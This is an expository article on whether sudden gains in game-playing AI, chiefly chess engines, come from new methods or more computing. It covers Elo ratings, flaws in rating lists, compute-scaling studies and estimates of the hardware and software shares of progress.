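# New methods and more computing as causes of sudden jumps in game-playing AI

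## Elo ratings, game engines and what counts as a jump

Game-playing programs have been test cases for artificial intelligence since the early days of computing, and they have left an unusually good record of how fast an AI ability can improve. The longest record is for chess, where testers began publishing regular ratings of the leading programs in the 1980s. The world champion was still much stronger than those programs, but today's play far better than any human. Chess programs improved because programmers found better methods and ran them on increasingly fast machines. Progress was mostly gradual, with occasional jumps, and forecasters still disagree about how much of each jump came from new methods and how much from more computing. The answer matters because analysts can project computing budgets some years ahead but can hardly project new methods at all.

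### What an Elo rating measures

For chess and most other two-player games, the usual measure of strength is the Elo rating. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, designed it for the US Chess Federation, and the World Chess Federation took it up around 1970. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If one player stands d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

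E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or 76%. For a gap of 400, 10^(−1) is 0.1 and E = 1/1.1, or 91%. A player who scores better than the formula predicts gains points, and one who scores worse loses them. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives some landmarks on the human scale: 2200 for a master, 2500 for a grandmaster, and 2882 for Magnus Carlsen at his peak in 2014.

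Expected score differs from the chance of winning because a draw counts as half a win. A 76% score over a hundred games can mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws, and Elo treats both results the same.

Dividing the expected score E by 1 − E gives the odds, which equal 10^(d/400). The odds are about 3.2 to 1 for a 200-point gap, 10 to 1 for a 400-point gap and about 32 to 1 for a 600-point gap. Each further 200 points multiplies the odds by about 3.2. So if the best program gains the same number of points each year, each year's best program has the same odds against its predecessor, and the graph of Elo against time is a straight line.

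Whether that progress is steady or exponential depends on the choice of scale, which the Elo formula doesn't determine. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy center, shows that exponentiating every rating produces a second scale, which it calls ExpElo, that compares players by ratios instead of differences. Both scales predict exactly the same results, but the straight line in Elo becomes an exponential curve in ExpElo. The post favors plain Elo because chess officials sort human players into classes 200 points wide. That custom shows how chess players like to talk about skill, but it gives no reason to think that the step from 3200 to 3400 represents the same amount of improvement as the step from 1400 to 1600. The contrast between "merely linear" progress in chess and exponential growth in computing therefore depends on measuring chess in Elo.

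### Inside an engine

A program that plays a game is called an engine, and most engines combine two parts. The first, evaluation, estimates how good a position is. A traditional chess engine starts with the values of the pieces. Regan puts a pawn at 100, a knight or bishop at 300 to 350, a rook at around 500 and a queen at 850 to 1,000. The engine then adjusts for other factors, such as the safety of the king. Programmers long chose these terms by hand and later tuned their weights through mass testing. Many newer engines use a neural network that has learned from data how to estimate a position's value.

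A game engine searches by looking ahead through possible moves and replies. Suppose White has two candidate moves. If White plays the first, Black's possible replies lead to positions evaluated at +3 and −1 for White. If White plays the second, they lead to +1 and +0.5. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so the first move is worth −1 and the second +0.5, and White plays the second. The engine repeats this calculation one half-move deeper each time until its time runs out.

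A typical chess position offers 30 to 40 legal moves, so without shortcuts, searching each extra half-move ahead multiplies the work. The project behind Stockfish, a free and very strong chess engine, estimates in its FAQ that a plain search would stall at 8 or perhaps 10 half-moves, even at millions of positions per second. Engines search much deeper by skipping most branches.

An engine depends on computing in two ways. Move-time compute is what it uses to choose a move during play, and it increases with a longer clock or a faster processor. Training compute is what developers use beforehand to produce the engine's learned parts. A handwritten evaluation needs almost no training compute. A neural network may need a great deal, yet need little computing to run. Stockfish's developers train its network on graphics processors, but the finished network evaluates a position on an ordinary processor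 in under a microsecond. A test that fixes the machine and the time per move holds move-time compute constant but lets training compute grow. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, adds a third category, the computing used to find a good design. Stockfish uses a substantial amount of this, since measuring one small improvement typically takes tens of thousands of games.

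A method change is a change in the algorithm, the network or the training procedure that alters playing strength at equal compute. Anyone who uses the term has to specify whether they mean compute during play or during training, because a new engine can use the same amount as the old one during play but far more during training.

### How big is a jump?

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures abrupt progress in years. It divides the gain since the last record by the past yearly rate of progress, then subtracts the years since that record. Say the best program has been gaining 40 points a year, and a new one appears 200 points above the old. That gain equals 200/40 = 5 years of progress at the past rate. The jump is five years if no time has passed since the last record, three years if two have passed, and zero if five have passed.

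AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) applied this method to ships, bridges, explosives and much else. It counts a jump as a "moderate" discontinuity if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and as a "large" one if it equals at least a hundred. Those are high thresholds for game programs. On a trend of 40 Elo points a year, ten years means 400 points, enough for the new champion to score 91% against the old one. A hundred years means 4,000 points, which is more than the whole distance from a beginner to the best engines, so a finding that chess had no large discontinuity would be almost automatic.

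The method also requires deciding what the earlier trend was. If the same trend is converted from one scale to the other, Elo and ExpElo give the same jump size, because the old trend would have reached the new level on the same date either way. But if an analyst draws a straight line on the ExpElo graph and extends the last year's rise, the 200-point gain in the example becomes a jump of about ten and a half years. AI Impacts assumes a straight line in Elo for chess, which seems sensible. Its figures still differ for the one notable jump in the Swedish chess list, when new test machines and a new leading program arrived together. *Historic trends in chess AI* dates the jump to 2008 and sizes it at four years, while elsewhere AI Impacts dates it to 2007 and sizes it at a bit over five.

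Measuring advances in years has another drawback, which is that the same advance looks bigger after a slow decade. Compute-equivalent gain doesn't depend on time. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) worked it out for language models in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The gain is C′/C, where C is the training compute used with the new method and C′ is the estimated training compute the old method would need to reach the same performance. The same calculation works for game engines with move-time compute, as long as it isn't mixed with training compute.

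Measuring an advance by how much extra compute the old method would need to match it can reverse a ranking by Elo. Suppose engine A's old method gains 100 points from every doubling of compute, while that of engine B, in another game, gains only 25. A new idea then lifts A by 200 points and B by 100 at equal compute. A's advance is twice as large in Elo, but its old method could have matched it with two doublings, a compute-equivalent gain of 4, while B's would have needed four doublings, a gain of 16. If more compute no longer improved the old method at all, the compute-equivalent gain would have no finite value.

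Describing a method's advantage with one number also assumes that the advantage is the same at every compute budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two cases. A new method may shift the line that links capability to the logarithm of compute, which gives the same benefit at every budget, or it may make the line steeper, so that the benefit grows with the budget. Methods that make the line steeper are scale-dependent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which examined the training of language models, reports that such methods can look modest in small trials and that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Scale-dependent methods also make it partly meaningless to divide credit between method and compute. Suppose an old method gains 100 points per doubling of compute and a new one gains 120, from the same starting point. After ten doublings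 the new method is 200 points ahead, and removing either the new method or the ten doublings would eliminate that lead.

A technique with a large compute-equivalent gain can still be expensive to use. One technique in the survey by Davidson and colleagues has a second model grade 100 candidate answers and submit the best. On a mathematics test, this improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, but it made each answer about 200 times as expensive to produce.

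### Where rating lists go wrong

Faults in the ratings carry over to all of these measures. The easiest mistake is to rate a program by matches against its own earlier versions. This can overstate its improvement, because a new version that fixes one weakness can exploit it in the old version in game after game, while other opponents never do. Engine developers disagree on how large the effect is. In the forum thread *self test*, Martin Sedlak reported that typically only about half of the gain he expected from self-testing showed up on a public list, while the developer of another engine, FabChess, usually saw the full gain.

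John Kominek, a hobbyist tester, described a more striking failure in De Billoëz's (2026) thread *Real engine ELO*. He let a range of Stockfish versions play one another at up to about 262,000 positions per move. Above that budget, each version played only copies of itself that had more or less computing. Versions 10 and 11 reached ratings above 4000, while the newer, stronger versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off near 3600. The older versions had gained their points by beating weaker copies of themselves. Kominek writes that 15.1 would thrash version 10 in a direct match at the highest budget.

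Even unrelated programs can distort the scale if they play alike. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that lists made only from computer games exaggerate the distance between programs, because the programs share the same strengths, especially short-range tactics, and the same blind spots. Sonas (2003), in *Computers vs computers and humans*, reported that the engine Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10 against people in each of two events in Argentina, although one field was 120 points weaker than the other, so it performed at 2740 in one event and 2620 in the other. More generally, Sonas found that top programs did worse than predicted against people rated more than 100 points below them and better than predicted against players above 2600.

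Among the strongest engines, frequent draws shrink rating gaps. Stockfish's FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is plainly better, but a 58.5% score is worth only about 60 Elo points. In a test posted in *HERT book is drawish*, Stockfish 11 drew 71% of its games against itself, and the much later Stockfish 16.1 drew 94% from the same set of openings. By July 2022 the top five entries on one public list were within four points of each other, according to a post in *Testing depend largely on good Openings* (2022). Testers now often start games from openings that favor one side, which widens the gaps again but makes the new ratings hard to compare with the old.

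Draws can put a ceiling on ratings. If an engine can always draw half its games, no opponent, even a perfect one, can score more than 75% against it or stand more than about 190 points above it. The Princeton post combined a version of this argument with an estimate from Regan's research to place perfect chess near 3600 and predict that ratings would flatten within a few years. De Billoëz quotes almost 3800 for Stockfish 17.1 on a list of fast games and 3600 on a list of slower ones. These ratings don't refute the estimate, because the lists are separate pools with no common zero point, and Kominek argues that fast games spread engines further apart. But because draws limit the gaps between ratings, a real advance in a recent engine can leave its rating almost unchanged.

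The zero point can also move within a single list. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), whose list supplies the data for most long histories of computer chess, set its level using several hundred games between programs and Swedish players, as its FAQ explained in a passage that Laight (1999) copied into the thread *Chess Tiger*. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF*, the association later lowered the list by roughly 180 points in total between 1985 and 1989, and by another 100 in 2000. An analyst who joins old printed lists without correcting for these changes will find rating drops that don't reflect weaker play.

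Test machines also change. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), the engine Arasan 23.4 is rated 3524 on the association's newer computer and 3439 on an older one, an 85-point difference with no change of program. The same list includes the first engine rated above 3600, Lc0, at 3610 after 297 games. By December, Lc0 had fallen to 3586 after 600 games (Sandin, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*, 2023). It still led, but only 17 points separated the top four engines, with error margins of about 30 to 50. Lc0 ran on a graphics card and its rivals on an ordinary processor, so the order at the top partly reflects a choice of hardware. A chart such as Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2025) shows none of this. It has one point per year from 1985 to 2023, with the earlier ones copied by hand from a Chess.com video of Swedish ratings. Such a chart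 is good evidence for a rise of many hundreds of points but nearly useless for identifying a jump of 50.

### Games without a long series

Poker has no record like this. Elo ratings are based on who wins, but a poker player can lose most hands and still come out ahead, so researchers measure average winnings per hand, in fractions of the compulsory bet. Because luck affects results so much, they need very many hands or special statistical corrections. It is also possible for player A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, which a single rating per player cannot represent. Researchers therefore also calculate, where they can, how much a perfect opponent would win from a program.

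Many Atari games have no opponent to rate, so researchers report the game's own score, often as a percentage of a human tester's. Dota 2 and StarCraft have opponents and public ladders with ratings, but their publishers keep changing the rules. Laboratories also tended to build one program, play some matches against professionals, sometimes under restrictions, and then move on. AI Impacts counts a result as a potential jump only if at least two earlier data points establish a trend. Several of the most famous victories in video games do not meet this requirement, so the main evidence of how sudden they were is the training curves and the human opponents.

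## How strength grows with computing when the method stays fixed

New methods and faster computers tend to arrive together, so we can't credit a jump in strength to one without knowing what the other does alone. Since the 1970s, programmers have measured the effect of computing by changing only the amount a program uses and seeing how its strength changes. At first they gave the program more time per move. Once programs began to learn, researchers could also give them more training.

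### More time for each move

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the chess machine Belle, ran the best-known early tests in the late 1970s. Belle searched to a set depth, so Thompson could play copies that differed only in depth against each other in twenty-game matches. A copy that searched 3 half-moves ahead scored 4 points out of 20 against one that searched 4 ahead, which scored 5½ out of 20 against one that searched 5 ahead. By the Elo formula, the deeper copy was about 240 points stronger in the first match and 170 in the second.

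Looking one half-move further ahead multiplied the work by about 5.5, or roughly two and a half doublings. A gain of 250 points per half-move is therefore 100 points per doubling, which was Thompson's estimate in 1982, according to the forum thread *Computer Chess Strength*. His second round of matches, between copies of Belle that looked 4 to 9 half-moves ahead, showed smaller gains above a rating of about 2000. Later writers have nevertheless described Belle's progress as almost linear. Twenty-game matches can't settle whether the gains shrink, because the margin of error on each match is well over 100 points.

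The gain per half-move has since fallen, to around 50 points according to an estimate in the same thread. But each extra half-move also takes less computing now. Modern engines skip most branches, so looking one half-move further often takes less than twice the time. The number of positions examined per move is therefore a more consistent measure than search depth.

Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used that yardstick on Stockfish 8, a 2016 version with a handwritten evaluation. Hippke started from the engine's published rating of 3302, which it had earned in a pool with dozens of other engines while examining about 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke then played it against a copy with half the time, that copy against one with a quarter of the original time, and so on through twelve halvings.

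| Positions per move (thousands) | Elo rating | Points lost in this halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476 | 3302 | – |
| 8,738 | 3288 | 14 |
| 4,369 | 3268 | 20 |
| 2,185 | 3240 | 28 |
| 1,092 | 3205 | 35 |
| 546 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8.5 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4.3 | 1903 | 335 |

The first four halvings of computing reduced playing strength by 97 points in total, the next four by 403 and the last four by 899. The same sixteenfold change in computing had about nine times as large an effect on a weak player's strength as on a strong player's.

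The individual steps are less reliable than the overall shape. Hippke's first match had only 100 games. If 70% of them were draws, which is typical when a strong engine plays itself, the margin of error is about 37 points either way, so the measured difference of 14 points could easily be due to chance. In the lower half of the table, Hippke played 1,000 games per match, which reduces the margin to roughly 20 to 30 points. The losses there still rise and fall, from 175 to 86 to 277 to 201 points, and sampling error is too small to explain that. One possible cause is that an engine deepens its search one half-move at a time, so some halvings reduce its depth by a half-move and others don't.

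Extra time adds little strength at the top, partly because of draws. Blass, in the forum thread *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, guessed that engines would gain more from doubled speed in a version of chess without draws. Another post in that thread gives a second reason: the longer an engine has already searched, the less often further search changes the move it prefers, and extra time that doesn't change the move adds no strength.

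In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos had the engine Houdini 3 play against itself, with one side searching twice as many positions per move. The ratio of wins to losses fell as the games got longer, although Laskos had assumed it would stay constant. The curve Laskos fitted to the ratio falls toward 1, at which point the side with more time wins no more often than it loses. More draws alone would not have lowered this ratio, so they can't be the whole explanation for the shrinking gain.

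The gain from each doubling of computing also starts to shrink at different points for different engines. Houdini 3 gained at least 70 Elo points per doubling until it reached about 4 million positions per move, as Hippke pointed out in reply to a reader, while Stockfish 8 fell below that level at around 1 million. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, a thread about the engine Komodo, one poster put the gain at about 90 points for going from 3 to 6 seconds per move and about 70 for going from 30 to 60. The figure of 70 points per doubling that chess programmers often quote is therefore roughly right only for some engines at common time limits.

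All of these tests pitted a program against itself, which can exaggerate differences. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) tested a program against an outside opponent. Braun trained a small neural network on games it played against itself, using eight graphics cards for two and a half days. The network then played Stockfish 13, which Braun limited to a fixed number of positions per move. The network's rating was 1,658 with no search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move (each search follows one line of play to a new position), 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The three tenfold increases thus added 469, 189 and 137 points. Braun used two strengths of Stockfish at each setting, and the two resulting estimates differ by as much as 128 points, but the gains shrink with each tenfold increase in both sets of estimates.

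DeepMind also found diminishing returns when it ran AlphaGo, its Go program, on more and more processors. But a program that gains little strength from a doubling of computing may still gain more than other programs do. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that DeepMind's later program AlphaZero improved more with thinking time than conventional engines did.

### More training

Plots of playing strength against training compute have been straighter. The clearest example is in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which used Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The game can't end in a draw, and changing the size of the board makes it harder or easier without changing the rules.

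Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method. The network suggests moves and evaluates positions, a tree search improves on its suggestions, and training then adjusts the network to better match the search's results. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against one another, 1,024 games per pair. The best snapshots also played MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of this size, to fix the top of the scale.

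For each amount of training compute, Jones took the best rating any network reached. The curve has the same shape on every board. It is flat at first, while the networks play no better than chance, then climbs in a nearly straight line, and flattens again at perfect play. On the climb, ten times the compute adds about 500 Elo points. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven, and curves fitted to the small boards predicted results on the larger ones well.

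Jones had wondered beforehand whether the curve would show spikes, which might mean that a network had suddenly discovered some key idea, but it showed none. This is good evidence that strength grows smoothly with computing in Hex, though Jones cautions that the smoothness could be peculiar to a game with such simple rules. The curve is also smoother because it plots the best of many networks rather than the progress of any one. A single network in the experiment improved along an S-shaped curve and then stopped improving.

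A straight line in Elo has a simple meaning for the odds. If a rating rises by c points for every tenfold increase in compute, then a program's strength on the ExpElo scale, where ratios give the odds, grows as a power of compute with exponent α = c/400. The expected score of program 1 against program 2 is

E = 1 / (1 + (C₂/C₁)^α)

where C₁ and C₂ are their training budgets. When α is 1, a program with twice the compute scores 1/(1 + ½), or two thirds, which is a lead of about 120 points.

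Jones reports this two-thirds figure for Hex and compares it to a toy game in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time. The toy game gives exactly 400 points per tenfold increase, and *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of language-model agents, uses that slope as a baseline for judging whether extra computing is used well. The slope for Hex is a little steeper. Neumann and Gros (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* that Jones's slope implies an exponent of about 1.3, so a program with twice the compute should win about 70% of its games.

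Neumann and Gros ran a similar experiment on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. They trained every configuration six times and rated 1,326 agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago. Ratings again rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute until play was nearly perfect. The exponent was 0.55 in both games, which means about 220 points per tenfold increase in compute, less than half the slope for Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why the slope is lower, but suggest that the cause could be the choice of games or that Jones made networks deeper as well as wider. When networks were trained long enough that training time didn't limit them, strength rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network, with an exponent of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago.

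The result also held in a recent test on single-player games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game. To get Elo ratings without opponents, they had all the agents play the same 1,024 levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in computing. The games' own scores were much harder to extrapolate, so some apparent jumps in video games may come from how the game awards points.

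| Study | Game | Elo points per tenfold training compute | Expected score with twice the compute | Compute needed for 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | about 500 | 70% | 2.5× |
| Neumann and Gros | Connect Four, Pentago | about 220 | 59% | 8× |
| Zheng and colleagues | Starpilot | 241 | 60% | 7× |
| Zheng and colleagues | Craftax | 224 | 60% | 8× |

Zheng and colleagues also used their fitted lines to predict results at higher compute. The predictions were close at ten times the compute used for fitting, but at a hundred times, the agents in both games fell about 80 points short. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase added 98 points instead of the expected 224. Some of the shortfall may be because the final runs used settings chosen by formula instead of by trial, but it could also be the start of a plateau.

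Even steady progress in Elo can look sudden to spectators. At the rate for Hex, a program with a tenth of its opponent's compute wins about 5% of its games, and one with ten times as much wins about 95%. If a laboratory's budget grew tenfold each year, its program could go from winning 5% of games against a given champion to winning 95% in two years, while its rating climbed at a constant rate. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that a win rate cannot exceed 100% but playing strength need not have a ceiling, so win rate can level off while strength keeps growing.

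### Why the lines are smooth, and where they break

Researchers in these studies keep the algorithm fixed but enlarge the network as the computing budget grows. If they only train one network for longer, the gains eventually stop. Braun kept training the chess network after the version described above and saw its rating level off. Braun estimated that further training might add tens of points, but that closing the gap of roughly 400 points to the upper end of the Stockfish 13 scale would probably require a different approach.

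Neumann and Gros found that the best way to use a fixed amount of training compute is to train a larger network and stop well before it has learned all it can. By their formula, the networks in AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero were far too small for the compute DeepMind used to train them, perhaps by a factor of up to 100. They add that the formula may not carry over from Connect Four to chess and Go. DeepMind also had a good reason to prefer small networks, which run faster during a game.

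In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) tried to explain why bigger networks improve so evenly by looking at how often each position occurs. Games start with the same few openings, then branch into many possible positions. When positions were ranked from most to least common, their frequency was roughly proportional to 1/rank, so the tenth most common position occurred about a tenth as often as the first. This pattern, known to linguists as Zipf's law, also describes how often words occur in a text.

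The networks evaluated common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though common positions come early in the game and are harder to solve by search. This suggests that a network learns positions roughly in order of frequency, and that a larger network learns more of the rare ones. Each additional position is rarer than the last and matters a little less, so strength grows gradually. To test the connection between frequency and strength, Neumann and Gros changed how randomly the programs chose their moves. This changed how often positions occurred, and the relation between network size and strength changed too. They concede that they lack a full theory deriving Elo ratings from these frequencies.

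In the same paper, Neumann and Gros report that ratings in checkers and in Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The networks hadn't reached perfect play, since Oware programs with different training settings scored higher. Neumann and Gros trace the problem to the way these games end. Captures empty the board, so many different games finish in the same few positions, which then become unusually common in the training data. In Oware, large networks learned these simple endings well but got worse at openings, which matter more. They suspect that openings are easier to forget because their estimated values keep shifting during training, while the result of an ending is already settled. Leaving late positions out of the training data wasn't enough to fix the problem. The evidence for checkers is weaker.

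Zheng and colleagues saw a milder reversal in Craftax. Over one range of training budgets, a smaller network overtook a larger one, apparently because agents were giving up combat to learn how to enter a dungeon. With more training, the larger network moved ahead again.

Cases like Oware matter to anyone looking for jumps. If a bigger network plays worse under the current method, a laboratory can have plenty of computing that it can't turn into strength. A change in the training procedure might then produce several years' worth of progress at once.

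### Training in place of search

Training compute and search during play can partly replace each other. Jones measured this on the 9×9 Hex board by having the same networks search between 1 and 512 positions per move. With ten times more training compute, a program could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search, so one that had needed 150 positions per move would need only 10. This relationship held until the search was down to a single position.

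Jones had thought of computing during play as much "cheaper" than computing during training, and was surprised that training and search could replace each other so easily. The paper's explanation is that a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. But a laboratory pays for training once and for search on every move, so heavy training makes sense for a program that will play many games.

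The rate varies between networks. Braun also trained a copy of the chess network with about one thirteenth as many parameters, and it reached only 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, about the same level the full network reached with 1,000. A hundred times more search barely made up for the smaller size, although the smaller network also ran faster and was trained differently.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used training to replace search during play entirely in chess. They collected 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion labeled examples. Then they trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict Stockfish's evaluations. During a game, the network scores each legal move and plays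 the one with the highest score, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs on the same site, its rating was only 2299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions that programs play on, that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The network also had some help from Stockfish in reaching 2895. It tended to make no progress in completely won positions, so when its top five moves all looked winning, the researchers had Stockfish confirm this and pick one of them.

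In a tournament among the programs in the study, the 9-million-parameter version rated 2025, the 136-million version 2259 and the 270-million version 2299. Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per legal move, which they were trained to imitate, rated 2711. Making the network 15 times larger added 234 points, and then doubling it added 40. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether still larger networks would close the gap or whether that would take a new design. The method needs a stronger program to learn from and is unlikely to go far beyond it.

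This program relies on search that the researchers ran in advance, instead of searching during each game. Stockfish did that search to label the data, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor. The researchers needed to do this only once, and the program uses the results in every game.

Search during play still makes engines stronger. In the same tournament, the network of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) scored 2418 when it chose the move leading to the position it valued most, and 2858 with a search of 400 simulations per move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a newer Leela network reaches grandmaster level without any search, though the paper's own match was only five games, all wins, against a player rated a little over 2100. The top-rated engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training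 Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela on one major list in April 2026.

### Spending or method?

In these studies, strength rose smoothly with computing as long as the method stayed the same, apart from reversals in Oware, checkers and Craftax, where larger networks did worse than smaller ones. This suggests that a sharp rise in strength from one year to the next requires either a sharp rise in computing or a change of method.

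Suppose the best program in some game gains 600 points in a year. On the slope for Hex, that would take about 16 times more training compute, and on the slope for Connect Four, more than 500 times. If training compute only tripled, that would explain roughly 240 of the 600 points on the Hex slope and 105 on the Connect Four slope, and something else must explain the rest. Because the estimate depends heavily on the slope, it helps to have measured the slope in the same game. Extra thinking time is an even less likely explanation for a leap by an engine that is already strong, since Stockfish 8 gained under 100 points from the last sixteenfold increase in its thinking time.

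Craftax shows how more computing alone can resemble a breakthrough. The best published result had been 20.6% of the maximum score when Zheng and colleagues reached 54.0% with a learning algorithm from 2016. Their agent trained on 135 billion frames of the game, compared with 4 billion for the earlier record holder. A list of record scores would not reveal that the new record came from such an old method. The two agents also used different networks and algorithms, so the extra training may not account for the whole improvement.

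A sudden jump in strength when spending on computing has hardly changed points to a new method. But even if spending rose enough to explain the jump, there may have been a new method too, because a laboratory has most reason to multiply its budget just after it finds something that works.

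## Dividing the credit between software and hardware in chess

Chess offers the best chance of separating the effects of software and hardware, because many old engines still run. Even so, estimates of hardware's share of the progress range from about a quarter to about nine tenths. They differ partly because they cover different years, and hardware improved faster in some decades than in others. Much of the disagreement also arises because analysts used methods that measure different things.

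### Fitting a line through the record

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected the Elo ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and their computing power, measured in positions examined per second. They fitted a straight line between Elo and the logarithm of computing power. The line rises by 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, which explains 88% of the variation in ratings. For Go programs since 1990, the slope is almost the same, at 246 points, but computing power explains only 49% of the variation.

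Computing's share of the progress in each game depends on the slope of the line and on how fast computing power grew. The percentages of variation explained, 88% and 49%, describe only how closely the programs cluster around the line, not computing's share of the progress. In chess, computing power grew by 38% a year, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase (10^0.14 is about 1.38). At 242 points per tenfold increase, that accounts for 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained in an average year, or 90%. In Go, computing power roughly doubled each year, which is 0.3 of a tenfold increase. That accounts for about 74 of the 84 points gained per year, or 88%.

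By this calculation, computing did about as much for Go as for chess, although the Go programs are scattered much more widely around their trend line. The Go figure is rough because the 84 points are an average since the 1970s, while the computing data start in 1990.

Both shares are probably too high. Software improved over the same decades as hardware, so a slope calculated from ratings and computing alone also includes the effects of everything that improved alongside computing. Suppose a tenfold increase in computing really added only 121 points, half the measured slope, and better software added another 17 points every year. With computing growing by 0.14 of a tenfold increase a year, programs would gain about 17 points a year from each source, or 34 in total. An analyst who plotted their ratings against computing would find an almost perfect fit, with a slope of about 242 points per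 tenfold increase, and computing would seem to explain the whole gain although it caused only half.

The number of positions searched per second, used as the measure of computing, also depends partly on software. On the same machine, more efficient code raises this number, and a slower but more accurate evaluation lowers it.

Thompson and colleagues cite engineers' experiments to defend their causal reading, and note that the team behind IBM's chess machine Deep Blue expected about 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed. This is good evidence that faster machines caused a large part of the gain. Using 200 points instead of 242 lowers computing's share to about 75%. But the value of extra speed depends on how strong a program already is, so an estimate from the 1990s may be wrong for the 1960s or the 2010s.

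They also repeated the analysis using changes in ratings and computing instead of their levels, which guards against mistaking two rising trends for cause and effect. The slope for chess dropped to 93 points per tenfold increase in computing, with a standard error of 55, and changes in computing explained only 3% of the changes in rating. The slope for Go stayed much closer to its original value, at 209. They call this a strict test, because programmers may need time to take advantage of new hardware. That is reasonable, but it means that part of what the main analysis credits to computing is software written for the new machines. Their conclusion allows for this by crediting computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

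### Subtracting the hardware

Another way to divide the credit is to estimate the gain from faster machines, subtract it from the total gain, and attribute the rest to software. Grace (2013) did this for chess in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. Programs had gained around 50 points a year over four decades, and Grace concluded that hardware was responsible for roughly half of that, but warned that the estimates were very noisy.

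The split between software and hardware depends on how much strength the analyst thinks a faster machine adds. According to Grace, Levy and Newborn valued each extra half-move of search at 200 rating points because the best programs had gained that much for each extra half-move that faster hardware allowed between 1978 and 1989. If they were right, hardware would explain all of the progress over those eleven years and programmers would have contributed nothing, which Grace considers implausible.

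A rating list that holds hardware constant avoids this problem, because any gain on it must come from software. On one such list, CCRL, Grace found that the engine Rybka improved by about 200 points between version 1.1, the best engine of 2006, and version 4.1. Komodo, the top engine in 2013, was 256 points above Rybka 1.1, an average software gain of about 37 points a year. However, nearly all of that gain came in a single jump, so the average may not represent other periods.

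Even when the software gain is known, the hardware gain is a guess. In the forum thread *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?*, a poster named Martin compared a gain of 600 points from software between 2003 and 2016 with an estimated 500 points from hardware. The hardware estimate assumes that speed doubled every 18 months and that each doubling was worth 60 points. But *the new chess world champion* (2014) reports that the accepted value of a doubling had fallen from 50 points to about 30 over ten years. At 30 points per doubling, Martin's hardware estimate falls to 260 points, and software's share of the total gain rises from 55% to 70%.

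*Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014) describes tests by Robert Hyatt, the developer of the engine Crafty, that measured the effects of software and speed on the same program. On the same machine, a 2010 version of Crafty was 360 rating points stronger than a version from 1995. The tests also suggested that each doubling of speed added about 80 points. Machines had become around a thousand times faster, which is about ten doublings, so hardware would add about 800 points and software would get about a third of the credit.

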